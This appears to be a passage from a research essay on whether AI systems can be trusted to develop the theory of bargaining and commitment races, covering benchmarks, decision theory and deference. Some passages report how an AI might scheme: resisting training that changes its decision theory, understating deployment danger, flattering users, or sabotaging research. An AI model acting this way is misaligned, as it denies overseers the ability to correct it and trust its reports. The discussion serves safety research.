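The ceiling for LMCA is below 100 because the experts' ratings are noisy. The score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The benchmark's creators estimate, from how much the experts agree with each other, that even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

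On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. If that is right, AI systems may soon judge short arguments about as well as the experts who rated them.

DTBench is the closest of the three in subject to conflict theory. Its questions are about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, as it is for the two copies in the demand game. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly, whereas random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. There is a right answer to what an evidential agent would do in the demand game, but no agreed answer to whether an agent ought to follow evidential decision theory. The index leaves out the 130 DTBench questions that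 ask about attitudes of that second kind.

These scores measure only part of what a researcher does. DTBench supplies the situation and the possible answers, and LMCA supplies the objection. A theorist would have to notice unprompted that B might be able to see A's choice, and that this changes the game. The LMCA team has a method for scoring arguments that models write, but the index does not yet include it.

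It is also hard to tell whether LMCA overstates how well models judge arguments. Critiques written by models tend to be weak, and long ones by the dataset's creators are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style. But the creators deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of arguments.

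The dataset also provides evidence that people can check this kind of work. Experts who rated the same argument agreed with one another more closely than models agreed with them. Four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. But agreement within a small group doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate, since the members may share blind spots. Cooper alone rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments. Most of the conflict theory work that people would have to check would also be longer and less familiar than these arguments.

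### What a reviewer lets through

A reviewer can be good at recognising sound arguments and still approve mostly unsound ones. Suppose an automated researcher produces 100 arguments about which commitments are safe to make, and 20 of them are sound. A human reviewer accepts 90% of the sound arguments and 40% of the unsound ones, so she approves 18 sound arguments and 32 unsound ones. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever unsound arguments are common and many of them are persuasive.

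Conclusions that depend on several arguments are less reliable. If a recommendation needs three of the accepted arguments, and each independently has a 36% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is about 5%.

Some ways of improving the process help much more than others.

| Change to the example | Sound accepted | Unsound accepted | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 32 | 36% |
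| A second, independent reviewer must also accept | 16.2 | 12.8 | 56% |
| 50 of the 100 arguments are sound | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| The reviewer accepts 10% of unsound arguments | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| The reviewer accepts 2.5% of unsound arguments | 18 | 2 | 90% |

The second reviewer helps this much only if her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. If both accept the same flawed arguments, the share stays at 36%. Specialists in a small field, who have read the same papers and often trained one another, may well miss the same errors.

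Better AI systems would produce sound arguments more often, but their unsound arguments might also become more convincing. If half of the arguments were sound, and a reviewer accepted 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones, 53% of the arguments she accepted would be sound. The risk is greater if developers train a system on reviewers' approval, because the training then rewards an unsound argument that persuades reviewers as much as a sound one.

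AI systems could do some of the reviewing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that fine-tuning a language model on expert ratings of conceptual arguments improved its agreement with experts on critiques it had not seen. This was mostly because the model became better at recognising poor critiques, many of which other models had written. The improvement remained when the critiques were reworded, so the model had learned to do more than recognise a style.

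How much such a judge would help depends on which unsound arguments it catches. If it removed half of the 32 unsound arguments our reviewer would have accepted, she would accept 34 arguments, of which 18 (53%) would be sound. If it caught only unsound arguments she would have rejected anyway, it would save her time without making the accepted arguments more reliable.

Saving time could be valuable in itself. The LMCA experts needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique of a short position. Suppose ten thousand automated researchers each wrote one such critique a day. At ten minutes per critique, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost ten months to rate a single day's output. People would have to let AI systems do most of the sorting and then decide how far to trust them.

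Superhuman systems that worked out the theory for their own use would still have to judge which of their arguments were sound, so the example applies to their judgement instead.

### Why the conceptual part may lag

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried current models on conflict theory itself. In its 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni writes that he and his colleagues found them "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given substantial context". He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it should carry much less weight than a benchmark score. He adds that models help with some conceptual tasks and that the range of these tasks may soon grow quickly.

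An example from the agenda shows why a model could score 98% on DTBench and still do badly at this research. Agents will be reluctant to take part in an SPI if it encourages others to demand more than they would have demanded without it. Suppose that A demands 60% of a resource whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. Whether the SPI has raised A's demand then depends on whether "without it" means that B refuses or that A knows beforehand that B will refuse, and specialists have not settled which meaning matters. A model that switches between the two meanings partway through can produce a fluent but useless analysis. A proof checker would not help, because either meaning can appear in a valid proof.

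Cooper and colleagues attribute the general weakness to training, which works best with plenty of data and reliable feedback on whether an answer is right. They cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, which found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. METR also noted, from public anecdotes, that agents were exceptionally strong at problems where they could try many approaches and easily check their progress. If training explains the difference, the October proofs are weaker evidence of AI's ability to do the conceptual part of conflict theory than their difficulty would suggest.

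Better models might not remove every obstacle. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what could go wrong, and DiGiovanni applies three of his categories to research on SPIs. An evaluation failure happens when people cannot tell whether an AI system has done the work well. Data scarcity is a lack of relevant examples and context. The third, which Carlsmith calls "shlep-scarcity", means that nobody has done the tedious groundwork, such as building the tools the AI systems would need.

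Evaluation is probably the hardest of these problems for conflict theory. Researchers can test some ideas about alignment by training a model and seeing how it behaves, but they have no comparable test of what a superintelligent bargainer should believe about its rivals. Data is also scarce, since the literature on SPIs dates only from 2022 and some known results are still unpublished. Specialists can help by writing down what they know, and the groundwork mostly takes effort.

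Carlsmith also discusses sabotage by AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. DiGiovanni is less concerned about this for SPIs, because an SPI benefits every party and a misaligned system has no clear reason to undermine it. That argument does not cover the parts of conflict theory meant to help developers judge how dangerous it would be to deploy a system, because a misaligned system that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to understate the danger.

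In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider what it would take to trust AI systems with work of this kind. They discuss full deference, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. This is much broader than handing over one research field. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly set sabotage aside and ask what else would be necessary. The systems would have to pursue people's interests faithfully even on large, confusing tasks whose results nobody can check effectively. They would also need good judgement in fields that provide little or no feedback.

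Greenblatt and Stastny hope that the first such systems need not be perfect, because a good enough system could improve the alignment and judgement of its successors, which would do the same for theirs. They call the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, they tentatively put the chance that the systems would manage the risks at more than 90%. Most of the difficulty is in getting that good start. They are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they are unsure how easily developers could reach it, and people cannot easily check the work of improving a successor's judgement. A system that reasons badly about commitments might pass those errors on to its successor while ordinary abilities kept improving.

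They recommend first relying on systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. For conflict theory, this favours using AI research assistants rather than the superhuman systems that would be parties to a future conflict.

People can also work with AI systems by handing over one task at a time, which Greenblatt and Stastny expect to be important well before people fully defer to AI systems. A group working on SPIs could already have a model search for a proof and Lean check it, while deciding for itself which theorem is worth proving.

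## Whether AI researchers would need correct foundations from us

An AI system could be very good at judging arguments and still build a bad theory of conflict if it started from the wrong foundations. These foundations include a decision theory, prior beliefs about other agents, and standards for telling good philosophical arguments from bad ones. A system will repair a mistake in them only if it can recognize the mistake by its own standards. The case for deferral assumes that people need not get any of these foundations right, because a capable system will find and repair its own mistakes.

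Two agents with the same decision theory can still choose differently if their prior beliefs differ. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), a study of how training changes a language model's views, gives an example. An evidential agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, and cooperating costs the agent one point and gives the copy two. If the agent is certain that it either always cooperates or always defects, but doesn't know which, its choice reveals what the copy will do. Cooperating is then worth 1 point and defecting 0, so it cooperates. But if it chooses partly at random and thinks every probability of cooperating from 0% to 100% is equally likely, its choice is weaker evidence. It should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is now worth 1/3 of a point and defecting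 2/3, so it defects.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which decision theories disagree. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

A causal agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what is in them and the second box adds $1,000. An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor expected. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one.

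Suppose the causal agent can rewrite its decision procedure on Monday and will face the boxes on Friday. If the predictor is going to study its program on Wednesday, the agent makes itself a one-boxer, because doing so will probably cause the predictor to put the million in the box. But if the predictor studied the program on Sunday, the rewrite comes too late to affect the boxes. The agent then sees no reason to give up the extra $1,000, even if it knows that the predictor foresaw on Sunday everything it would think on Monday. It takes both boxes and almost certainly leaves with $1,000.

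The causal agent would therefore choose to take one box if the prediction comes after the rewrite and two if it came before. An evidential agent with the same opportunity would choose one box in both cases. The theory each agent starts with thus shapes the theory it ends up endorsing. Commenters on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past* call the causal agent's new theory "Son-of-CDT", after causal decision theory (CDT). One concludes that a causal agent cannot really fix itself, because its successor still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite.

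The same gap could leave an agent open to threats. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who has an AI system's original source code and makes a threat only if the code shows that the system will pay. The blackmailer would not threaten a system whose original code showed that it would refuse. But a causal agent sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse, because this would not change the original code on which the blackmailer relies. The paper concludes that self-modifying systems close to causal decision theory would not converge on a satisfactory procedure, and that evidential decision theory is unstable for similar reasons.

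The Parfit's hitchhiker case illustrates the evidential agent's trouble. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. An evidential agent in town already knows that it has been rescued, so paying is no longer evidence of rescue, and it keeps its money. It will want to bind itself to pay if it thinks about this in the desert, but not if it first thinks about it in town.

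A committed causal theorist would deny that these agents are irrational. She would say that after Sunday's prediction nobody can affect whether the million is there, and the extra $1,000 is still there to take. The agents have made no error by their own standards, so more intelligence need not change their minds. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that decision-theoretic attitudes "aren't self-correcting". He asks how far later AI systems' incentives to use SPIs might therefore depend on the attitudes of earlier AI systems and people, even if nobody deliberately locks those attitudes in.

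A causal agent might still reach the evidential agent's answer by changing its beliefs instead of its decision theory. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether beliefs about which situation one is in could make causal reasoning support the policy that would have been best in advance. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, and that the agent cares about what its real counterpart receives. The agent can't rule out that it is the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. It should therefore take one box if it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. Causal decision theory can thus recommend taking one box, but only to an agent with suitable beliefs about simulations, and those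 beliefs are also part of the agent's foundations.

Evidence corrects many bad beliefs, but an updateless agent deliberately limits how far later evidence can change its policy. Suppose such an agent plays the demand game against rivals who can predict its policy. It believes that 90% of them yield to a firm agent and the rest always insist, so it expects an average payoff of 0.9 × 70 = 63 from always insisting. If it is known to yield to anyone who insists, its rivals will insist and it will get 30. It therefore adopts the firm policy and keeps to it even after learning that a particular rival always insists, in which case both get nothing. If only 30% of rivals yield to firmness, the policy's average payoff is 21, less than the 30 from yielding, so the agent should not have adopted it. It may not learn this from experience until after its most important conflict.

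An agent may also resist other people's attempts to correct it. According to *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming*, an AI system with long-term goals could resist training that would change its decision theory, because it expects the new theory to make it worse at pursuing those goals. It would resist only if the change looked harmful by its current theory, so an agent that uses causal decision theory might welcome training to take one box in Newcomb problems where the prediction is made after the training. The post suggests that this resistance would appear later in training than resistance to changes in goals, because it requires more elaborate reasoning, but would be more likely to succeed if it appeared.

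Safety researchers also want stability. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. One reason to study this is to ensure that an AI system will not want to remove its own safeguards. But a system that reliably preserves a good decision theory might preserve a bad one just as reliably.

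### Whether success selects one decision theory

Competition might instead correct mistaken decision theories. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one might expect agents with evidential or updateless theories to grow rich and drive out the others. DiGiovanni argued against this in his 2023 post on game theory and decision theory, although he is very sympathetic to one-boxing.

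He holds that no neutral measure of success favours one theory over the others. Evidential agents succeed by definition if success means doing well given what one's choice is evidence for, and updateless agents do if it means choosing the policy whose prospects looked best in advance. A causal theorist accepts neither measure because she thinks the one-boxer passed up $1,000.

Causal agents can gain resources by making commitments, which complicates the seemingly more neutral test of counting resources. DiGiovanni discusses an example from Nate Soares, who defends theories on which agents can cooperate because their reasoning is linked. A market will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades, each with a 50% chance. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and the other does the reverse. They can't make side payments. A policy of accepting either trade is worth almost $500,000 to each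 of them, but whoever is about to lose the dollar has a reason to refuse. Soares expects agents with his preferred theories to accept anyway. DiGiovanni replies that causal agents could commit beforehand to accepting and gain the same money.

A supporter of Soares could object that Soares's agents, unlike causal agents, don't need to foresee the trade. DiGiovanni answers that an agent that adopted their kind of decision theory earlier has also committed in advance. If Bob adopts it only now, someone still has to show that his reasoning is linked closely enough to Alice's for his choice to determine hers.

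This shows only that causal agents could match the others if they commit well. A causal agent that doesn't think of a situation in time will lose money, because a commitment can't influence predictions made before it. How much it loses depends on how often such situations occur, which DiGiovanni thinks people overestimate. For example, a job candidate who resolves to be bold may appear more confident and so impress the interviewer, but that is an ordinary causal benefit of the resolution. AI systems may meet more real cases than people do, because they can have exact copies and rivals may be able to read their code.

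Training, which developers control, also selects among ways of making decisions. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a class of reinforcement-learning methods, which train a system by rewarding its actions, favours causal behaviour in certain environments. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more*, the result covers settings where rewards depend on the system's general policy as well as its particular action. In these settings, value-based methods that explore enough can converge only to policies characteristic of causal decision theory, such as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

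A model playing against copies of itself shows why. In the game where a player can give up one point to give the other player two, suppose the model cooperates 90% of the time. Cooperating scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, and defecting scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training reinforces the higher-scoring action, so the model defects more often. Its copies change with it, and eventually they all defect and score nothing, which is less than they scored at the start, even though each step of training reinforced the action that scored higher at the time.

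The Kimi study tested whether this kind of training also changes what a model says about decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model, on 32 short scenarios with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. None used terms such as "cooperate", "defect" or "decision theory", though the model reliably recognised the problem. After 70 training steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked for the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and two switched the other way. The model still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly, so its preference between the theories had changed but it still mostly understood them.

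In one question, the researchers told the model that LessWrong users favoured one-boxing by about nine to one in a 2013 survey, and asked which theory it agreed with more. The share of causal answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%. Responses that chose causal decision theory also tended to be more negative about LessWrong, and some dismissed its users as amateurs. The researchers found little sign that training had made the model more hostile to the forum in general, and the negative remarks seemed to follow from the model's preference for the causal theory. If so, an agent's decision theory can influence whose disagreement it counts as evidence, which makes a mistaken theory harder to correct.

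The researchers designed the experiment to make the effect easy to detect, and they doubt companies will train models in environments that copy the problem so directly. They also say developers might easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Reward seekers will probably behave* that reward-seeking models will probably act according to causal decision theory. A commenter there questions how fundamental this connection is, because it relies on the randomness in a model's actions being unrelated to anything else in its environment.

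Stronger models have so far favoured causal decision theory less. In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their favourite 100 times out of 100. This theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Capable systems may be reasoning their way to a better theory. A commenter suggests instead that the models are telling users what they expect them to want to hear, since people who ask about such theories tend to like them.

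Developers could also push in the opposite direction by rewarding a team of copies for its total score. Mutual cooperation would then earn the most, and training would reinforce it. Developers may therefore be giving their systems a decision theory, intentionally or not, when they choose how to reward agents that work together.

### A lower bar

People might not have to give AI systems the right decision theory if the systems were willing to learn from people. Paul Christiano suggested this in an online exchange with Wei Dai, who had earlier developed updateless decision theory. In Christiano's view, an AI system needs to want to defer to human views about philosophy, and to understand roughly how people want to reflect and how they want to manage their uncertainty in the meantime. He compared such a system to an employee who thinks a hundred times faster than his employer but is bad at philosophy,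 and who can refer philosophical questions to her instead of resolving them himself.

Christiano distinguished two goals. One is to improve people's philosophical understanding, which would help them make better decisions. The other is to avoid handing civilisation to AI systems in a way that permanently distorts its values. He considered the second much more important and thought a method could achieve it without the first. If he is right, people could now build AI systems that defer to them, and could leave decision theory until later.

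Dai doubted that the employee would know when to ask. Most people do not notice that they should be uncertain about decision theory or ethics, and a system might learn to recognise today's philosophical problems without recognising new ones. He also described a negotiation in which another AI system proposes merging with yours under a new design, which it claims would divide control fairly according to their bargaining power. Every second of delay weakens your position. Your system finds no obvious flaw, but it can't evaluate some of the arguments. It warns you not to read them yourself, because a superintelligence wrote them and they might manipulate you.

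Christiano replied that people could give philosophical guidance during training, using made-up cases, so that the system would not have to consult them under such pressure. If it couldn't learn to handle these questions from training, he thought any other approach would have difficulty too. He saw no cases in which a philosophical error would cause people to lose control, unless a philosophical argument gave them a reason to cede it, as in the bargaining example. He still didn't expect the harm to be large, but said he hadn't thought of bargaining in this way before and wanted to consider it further.

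For most of philosophy, then, the lower standard may be enough, because people can correct a mistake about, say, the nature of numbers later. But conflict theory falls under the exception Christiano allowed, in which a system must act on a philosophical view before people have had time to consider it.

Deferring to people is also difficult when they disagree. *Can you control the past* cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave another answer, often because they were undecided or did not know the problem well enough. Respondents to the LessWrong survey favoured taking one box by a wide margin. An AI system deferring to people would have to decide whose views count, or find a way to act while the question is unsettled.

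The system could weigh the theories by how likely each is to be right and by the stakes according to each. Suppose it gives evidential decision theory a 1% chance of being right and causal decision theory 99%. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box gains $979,000 according to evidential decision theory and loses $1,000 according to causal decision theory. Weighted by their probabilities, that is a gain of $9,790 against a loss of $990, so the system takes one box. But this rule lets an unlikely theory determine the choice whenever the stakes are high enough according to that theory. A threatener could exploit this by appealing to a theory on which refusal would be catastrophic. Choosing a safer rule requires some of the theory that the lower bar was supposed to make unnecessary.

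Telling a system to keep its options open raises a similar problem. If A is known to postpone all commitments until it has reflected, B can insist in the demand game and leave A with 30. That is still better for A than a collision, so the instruction may be a good one. But it is also a bargaining policy that gives B an advantage, and a developer who does not know this may drop the policy when a competitor exploits it. Dai had a related concern about deference in general, expecting that if it required sacrifices, many people would give it up once their AI system offered an apparently persuasive argument for something simpler.

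Even a rule that requires human approval can block a useful option. DiGiovanni imagines developers who have not thought about surrogate goals and who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. A surrogate goal is one added to an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cares about. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further harm. DiGiovanni suggests a short exception that would allow a surrogate goal when the system cannot consult people. To write that exception, developers would have to know what a surrogate goal is and why the system might need one.

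DiGiovanni's 2025 post on "wisdom" identifies foundational topics for aligned AI systems to work through before they make irreversible decisions. People would not have to supply the answers, but they would have to choose the topics rather than simply hope that a clever system will be wise. The system would also have to recognise which decisions are irreversible. For example, it might mistake a promise about how a successor will bargain for a minor technical setting, even though no one can withdraw the promise once a rival has relied on it.

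People could probably provide this much without settling which decision theory is correct. They would need to teach a system to recognise commitments, to know when experts disagree about them, and to be suspicious of its own confidence on such matters. *Decision theory guarding is sufficient for scheming* makes a related point about plans to build corrigible systems, which accept correction from people. By definition, such a system would also accept correction to its decision theory, so the usual plan for aligning its values would cover this problem. But the post adds that this makes it harder to get a system that is corrigible enough to begin with, and its author doesn't know how much harder.

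The premise about foundations is therefore easier to defend for AI research assistants than for superhuman systems that bargain on their own behalf. An assistant that prefers causal decision theory can still work out what evidential or updateless agents would do, as Kimi's factual answers suggest, and people can ask it to argue for each theory. Its preferences could bias which results it recommends, but they would not determine how another system bargains unless people accepted those recommendations. DiGiovanni warns that these attitudes don't correct themselves. He still hopes to delegate the question of how they shape incentives to use SPIs to future AI research assistants, because he considers it less tractable or urgent than others on his agenda.

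## Whether the theory would arrive before the decisions that need it

AI research assistants with sound foundations would help little if they worked out the theory of conflict too late. The premise that AI systems will have the theory in time is hardest to defend for commitments, because a party to a bargain can sometimes gain by committing itself before it has thought very much. AI systems may therefore need the theory long before any bargaining starts.

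### Why it pays to commit early

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains how this can happen with agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because by then resisting would leave it worse off. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. Concern for reputation usually restrains them, since giving in to one bully invites others, but it may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

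In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because he must then swerve or crash. The demand game works the same way. A gets 70 of the 100 units if it is the first to visibly commit to insisting, and 30 if B is.

Learning about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage. Suppose B expects A to check what B has committed to and then choose its best reply. B can safely bind itself to insist, because A will find out and yield. If A had bound itself to insist without checking, and B had known this, B would have yielded, so A gets 40 units less by checking. Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean that an agent commits before it has learned of the other's commitments, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. Two agents can therefore race in this sense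 years before they meet.

A commenter objected that a driver can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, since nobody gains by throwing away a wheel if the other driver can't see it. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself like a commitment, because the driver will act on whatever she believed beforehand. Two blindfolded drivers who each believe the other will swerve will crash.

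Two agents can end up at war even if neither wants more than its fair share. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference and cannot stop themselves from fighting.

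The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard rules for dividing a gain, and they can disagree widely. Suppose A and B must share 100 units of computing power, of which A could use all and B could use only 50. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two gains. This is 50 each, since 50 × 50 is 2,500, while 60 × 40 is 2,400. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, here two thirds, so A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. If A believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B in the Nash solution, they demand 116.7 units between them, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

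Kokotajlo argues that although AGIs would have a reason to learn more before doing anything drastic, the advantage of committing early would push them to act sooner than is good for them collectively. When they commit, they might understand the problem less well than people do now. He also thinks AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can, because they can alter their own code. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he describes his claims as vague and weakly held. But if he is right about the incentive, AI systems would face it before they had done the research that deferral leaves to them.

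### Whether sane agents would race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that only agents that behave like idiots would get into commitment races. If somebody demanded $6 out of $10 from him when he thought $5 was fair, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, so it would be better to ask for $5. By the same rule, he would agree to a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. Committing to the demand earlier wouldn't help, because the odds would be the same.

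This works if the counterpart chooses its demand based on what it expects to earn. But a counterpart that has already bound itself to demand $6 cannot respond to the odds, so both get nothing about one time in six. DiGiovanni found the same weakness in the policy of rejecting offers in proportion to how unfair they are. The counterpart could also use the same method to punish anyone whose idea of fairness is too far from its own. Each would then be punishing the other to change its behavior, with no agreed reason for either to stop first.

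Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases safely, but he was less confident about the AGIs that people will actually build. If experts were asked today what rationality is, they would offer causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or standard game theory, and he thinks agents built on any of these could get into races. Developers might build in one of these theories, or a system might pick up similar habits from its environment in what Kokotajlo calls a "young dumb early stage". The system might already be in a race by the time it could redesign itself.

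Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and found it plausible that very capable agents would simply race as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky then said that he didn't know how to solve the underlying problem either, and had only been describing properties that a solution should have. An early AGI would therefore have to solve a problem that specialists have failed to solve for years, and do so before making its first important commitment.

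### An argument that there is no hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have plenty of time to think carefully about what to commit to. The post is mostly about acausal trade, in which parties that cannot communicate bargain by simulating one another. Such a party faces only two deadlines, neither of them urgent. It must commit before it simulates the others and reads their commitments, and before its own reasoning requires too much computation for them to simulate.

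Thought experiments about commitment races often feature an agent so simple that anyone who thinks about it realises it will never negotiate. The post compares it to a rock with an ultimatum. A real agent like this would either be too stupid to have any power or have been made by cleverer agents, in which case other parties would really be bargaining with its makers.

Two careful superintelligences that commit without looking could still demand too much between them. The post's remedy is to make the punishment proportionate. Suppose each commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both begin with 50% and lose a point, which leaves them at 49%. They are now two points short, so each destroys one more point, and the process continues in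 ever smaller steps. It stops at a share *x* that satisfies

*x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 47. Each side gets 47% instead of 50%. The extra punishment is necessary because otherwise an agent could demand 70% without risk. If the other side had asked for only 30%, the greedy agent would get its 70%, and if not, it would still get as much as a modest demand would have earned.

The rule destroys three points of pie for each point of overlap until nothing is left, so an overlap of two points destroyed six. If both sides demanded 60%, each would get 20%. In the dispute over computing power, where the demands overlapped by 16.7 units, half of the computing power would be lost. In the demand game, where the two insistent agents overlap by 40 units, the rule would destroy everything. The scheme therefore works well only if the agents already have similar ideas of what is fair. According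 to the post, superintelligences should reach similar ideas by allowing for each other's biases and meeting in the middle.

The post's author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, they put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for a threat to reach it before it had committed. Three days later, they reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any agent that had turned itself into a rock with an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This would improve its dealings with such rocks without encouraging more of them, since the exception covers only agents it couldn't have influenced. But if agents reason like this, those that turn themselves into rocks without thinking will win, and the race resumes. The author still thought the scheme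 could stop a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

A commenter had offered a different reason to refuse, that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most rocks were former bullies that had hidden their origins, others would learn to refuse all rocks, and the trick would stop working. The author conceded that this explanation might be better than the one in the post, but was less certain than before that commitment races end fairly.

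Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply to superintelligences that can choose when to look at one another, and rivals on Earth may not have that choice. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined a used-car buyer who calls off the deal if the seller thinks about it for more than ten computing cycles. The seller can rely only on what it worked out beforehand, even if one more cycle would have been enough to find the right answer.

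### What an updateless agent can repair

An updateless agent might not need to hurry to make commitments either. When it meets a situation it hasn't foreseen, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had thought of that situation earlier, and then do that, even though its younger, less capable self never made the commitment.

Updatelessness would prevent many careless mistakes. Suppose an agent commits to fighting anyone who demands more than half of a resource, then meets a counterpart that produced 80% of it. If the commitment were rigid, the agent would fight over a reasonable request. An updateless agent would make an exception, because it would recognize that it would have wanted one for such cases. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness, or conditional commitments more generally, seems to solve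 the problem of commitments that overlook basic contingencies.

But he argues that commitment races also arise because each agent gains by limiting how much its decisions depend on the other's. In the demand game, an agent expects to do better with a policy of always insisting than by being known to yield if it believes that more than 43% of its rivals will yield to a firm agent. If A and B each put the figure at 50%, both adopt the policy and get nothing when they meet. Each foresaw this risk and accepted it, so neither overlooked anything.

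Yudkowsky has objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He says such an agent can learn whatever it likes because it will respond as its past self would have wanted. That is true, but the past self must still decide whether the agent's demands should depend on what it learns about its rivals. Agents with different initial beliefs may decide differently, and they must decide before they know which beliefs were right.

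It is also unclear how much an agent should imagine its past self knowing when it asks what it would have committed to earlier. Kokotajlo points out that the agent's present intelligence includes knowledge of how the world has turned out. If the imagined past self knows that bullies are common, it may decide to give in to them, and the agent gains nothing from being updateless. If the agent removes too much knowledge, the imagined self will make foolish commitments. Kokotajlo said he had heard of several ways to decide how much to remove, but as far as he remembered none of them worked.

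### Power before theory

An AI system can take part in high-stakes bargaining without being good at conflict theory. It only needs something that others want or fear, and some way of committing itself to a course of action. A government might put a fast, well-informed system in charge of air defence or trade talks, and the system might then make a lasting commitment by writing instructions for its successor. Conflict theory, however, requires conceptual judgement, which has lagged behind AI systems' ability to prove theorems. If this continues, AI systems will be able to make disastrous commitments before any of them can reliably identify such commitments.

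The theory could also come first. Developers can use a system for research as soon as it is trained, whereas governments may take years to let one negotiate on their behalf. In the meantime, the system could study commitment races. But developers can ensure this order only while they control the system, and competition may tempt them to deploy it before the research is done.

Kokotajlo expects AGIs to handle threats and bargaining much better than people do, and he notes that human society mostly functions even though people are bad at both. He says most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it. Dai asked why AGIs would do better than people if they learned from people or deferred to them on these questions. Kokotajlo agreed that AGIs that defer would perform at roughly a human level. If AGI does lead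 to terrible conflict on Earth, he thinks there is a good chance, possibly above one half, that such deference will be the reason. So if people leave the theory to AI systems, those systems may still depend on people to work it out.

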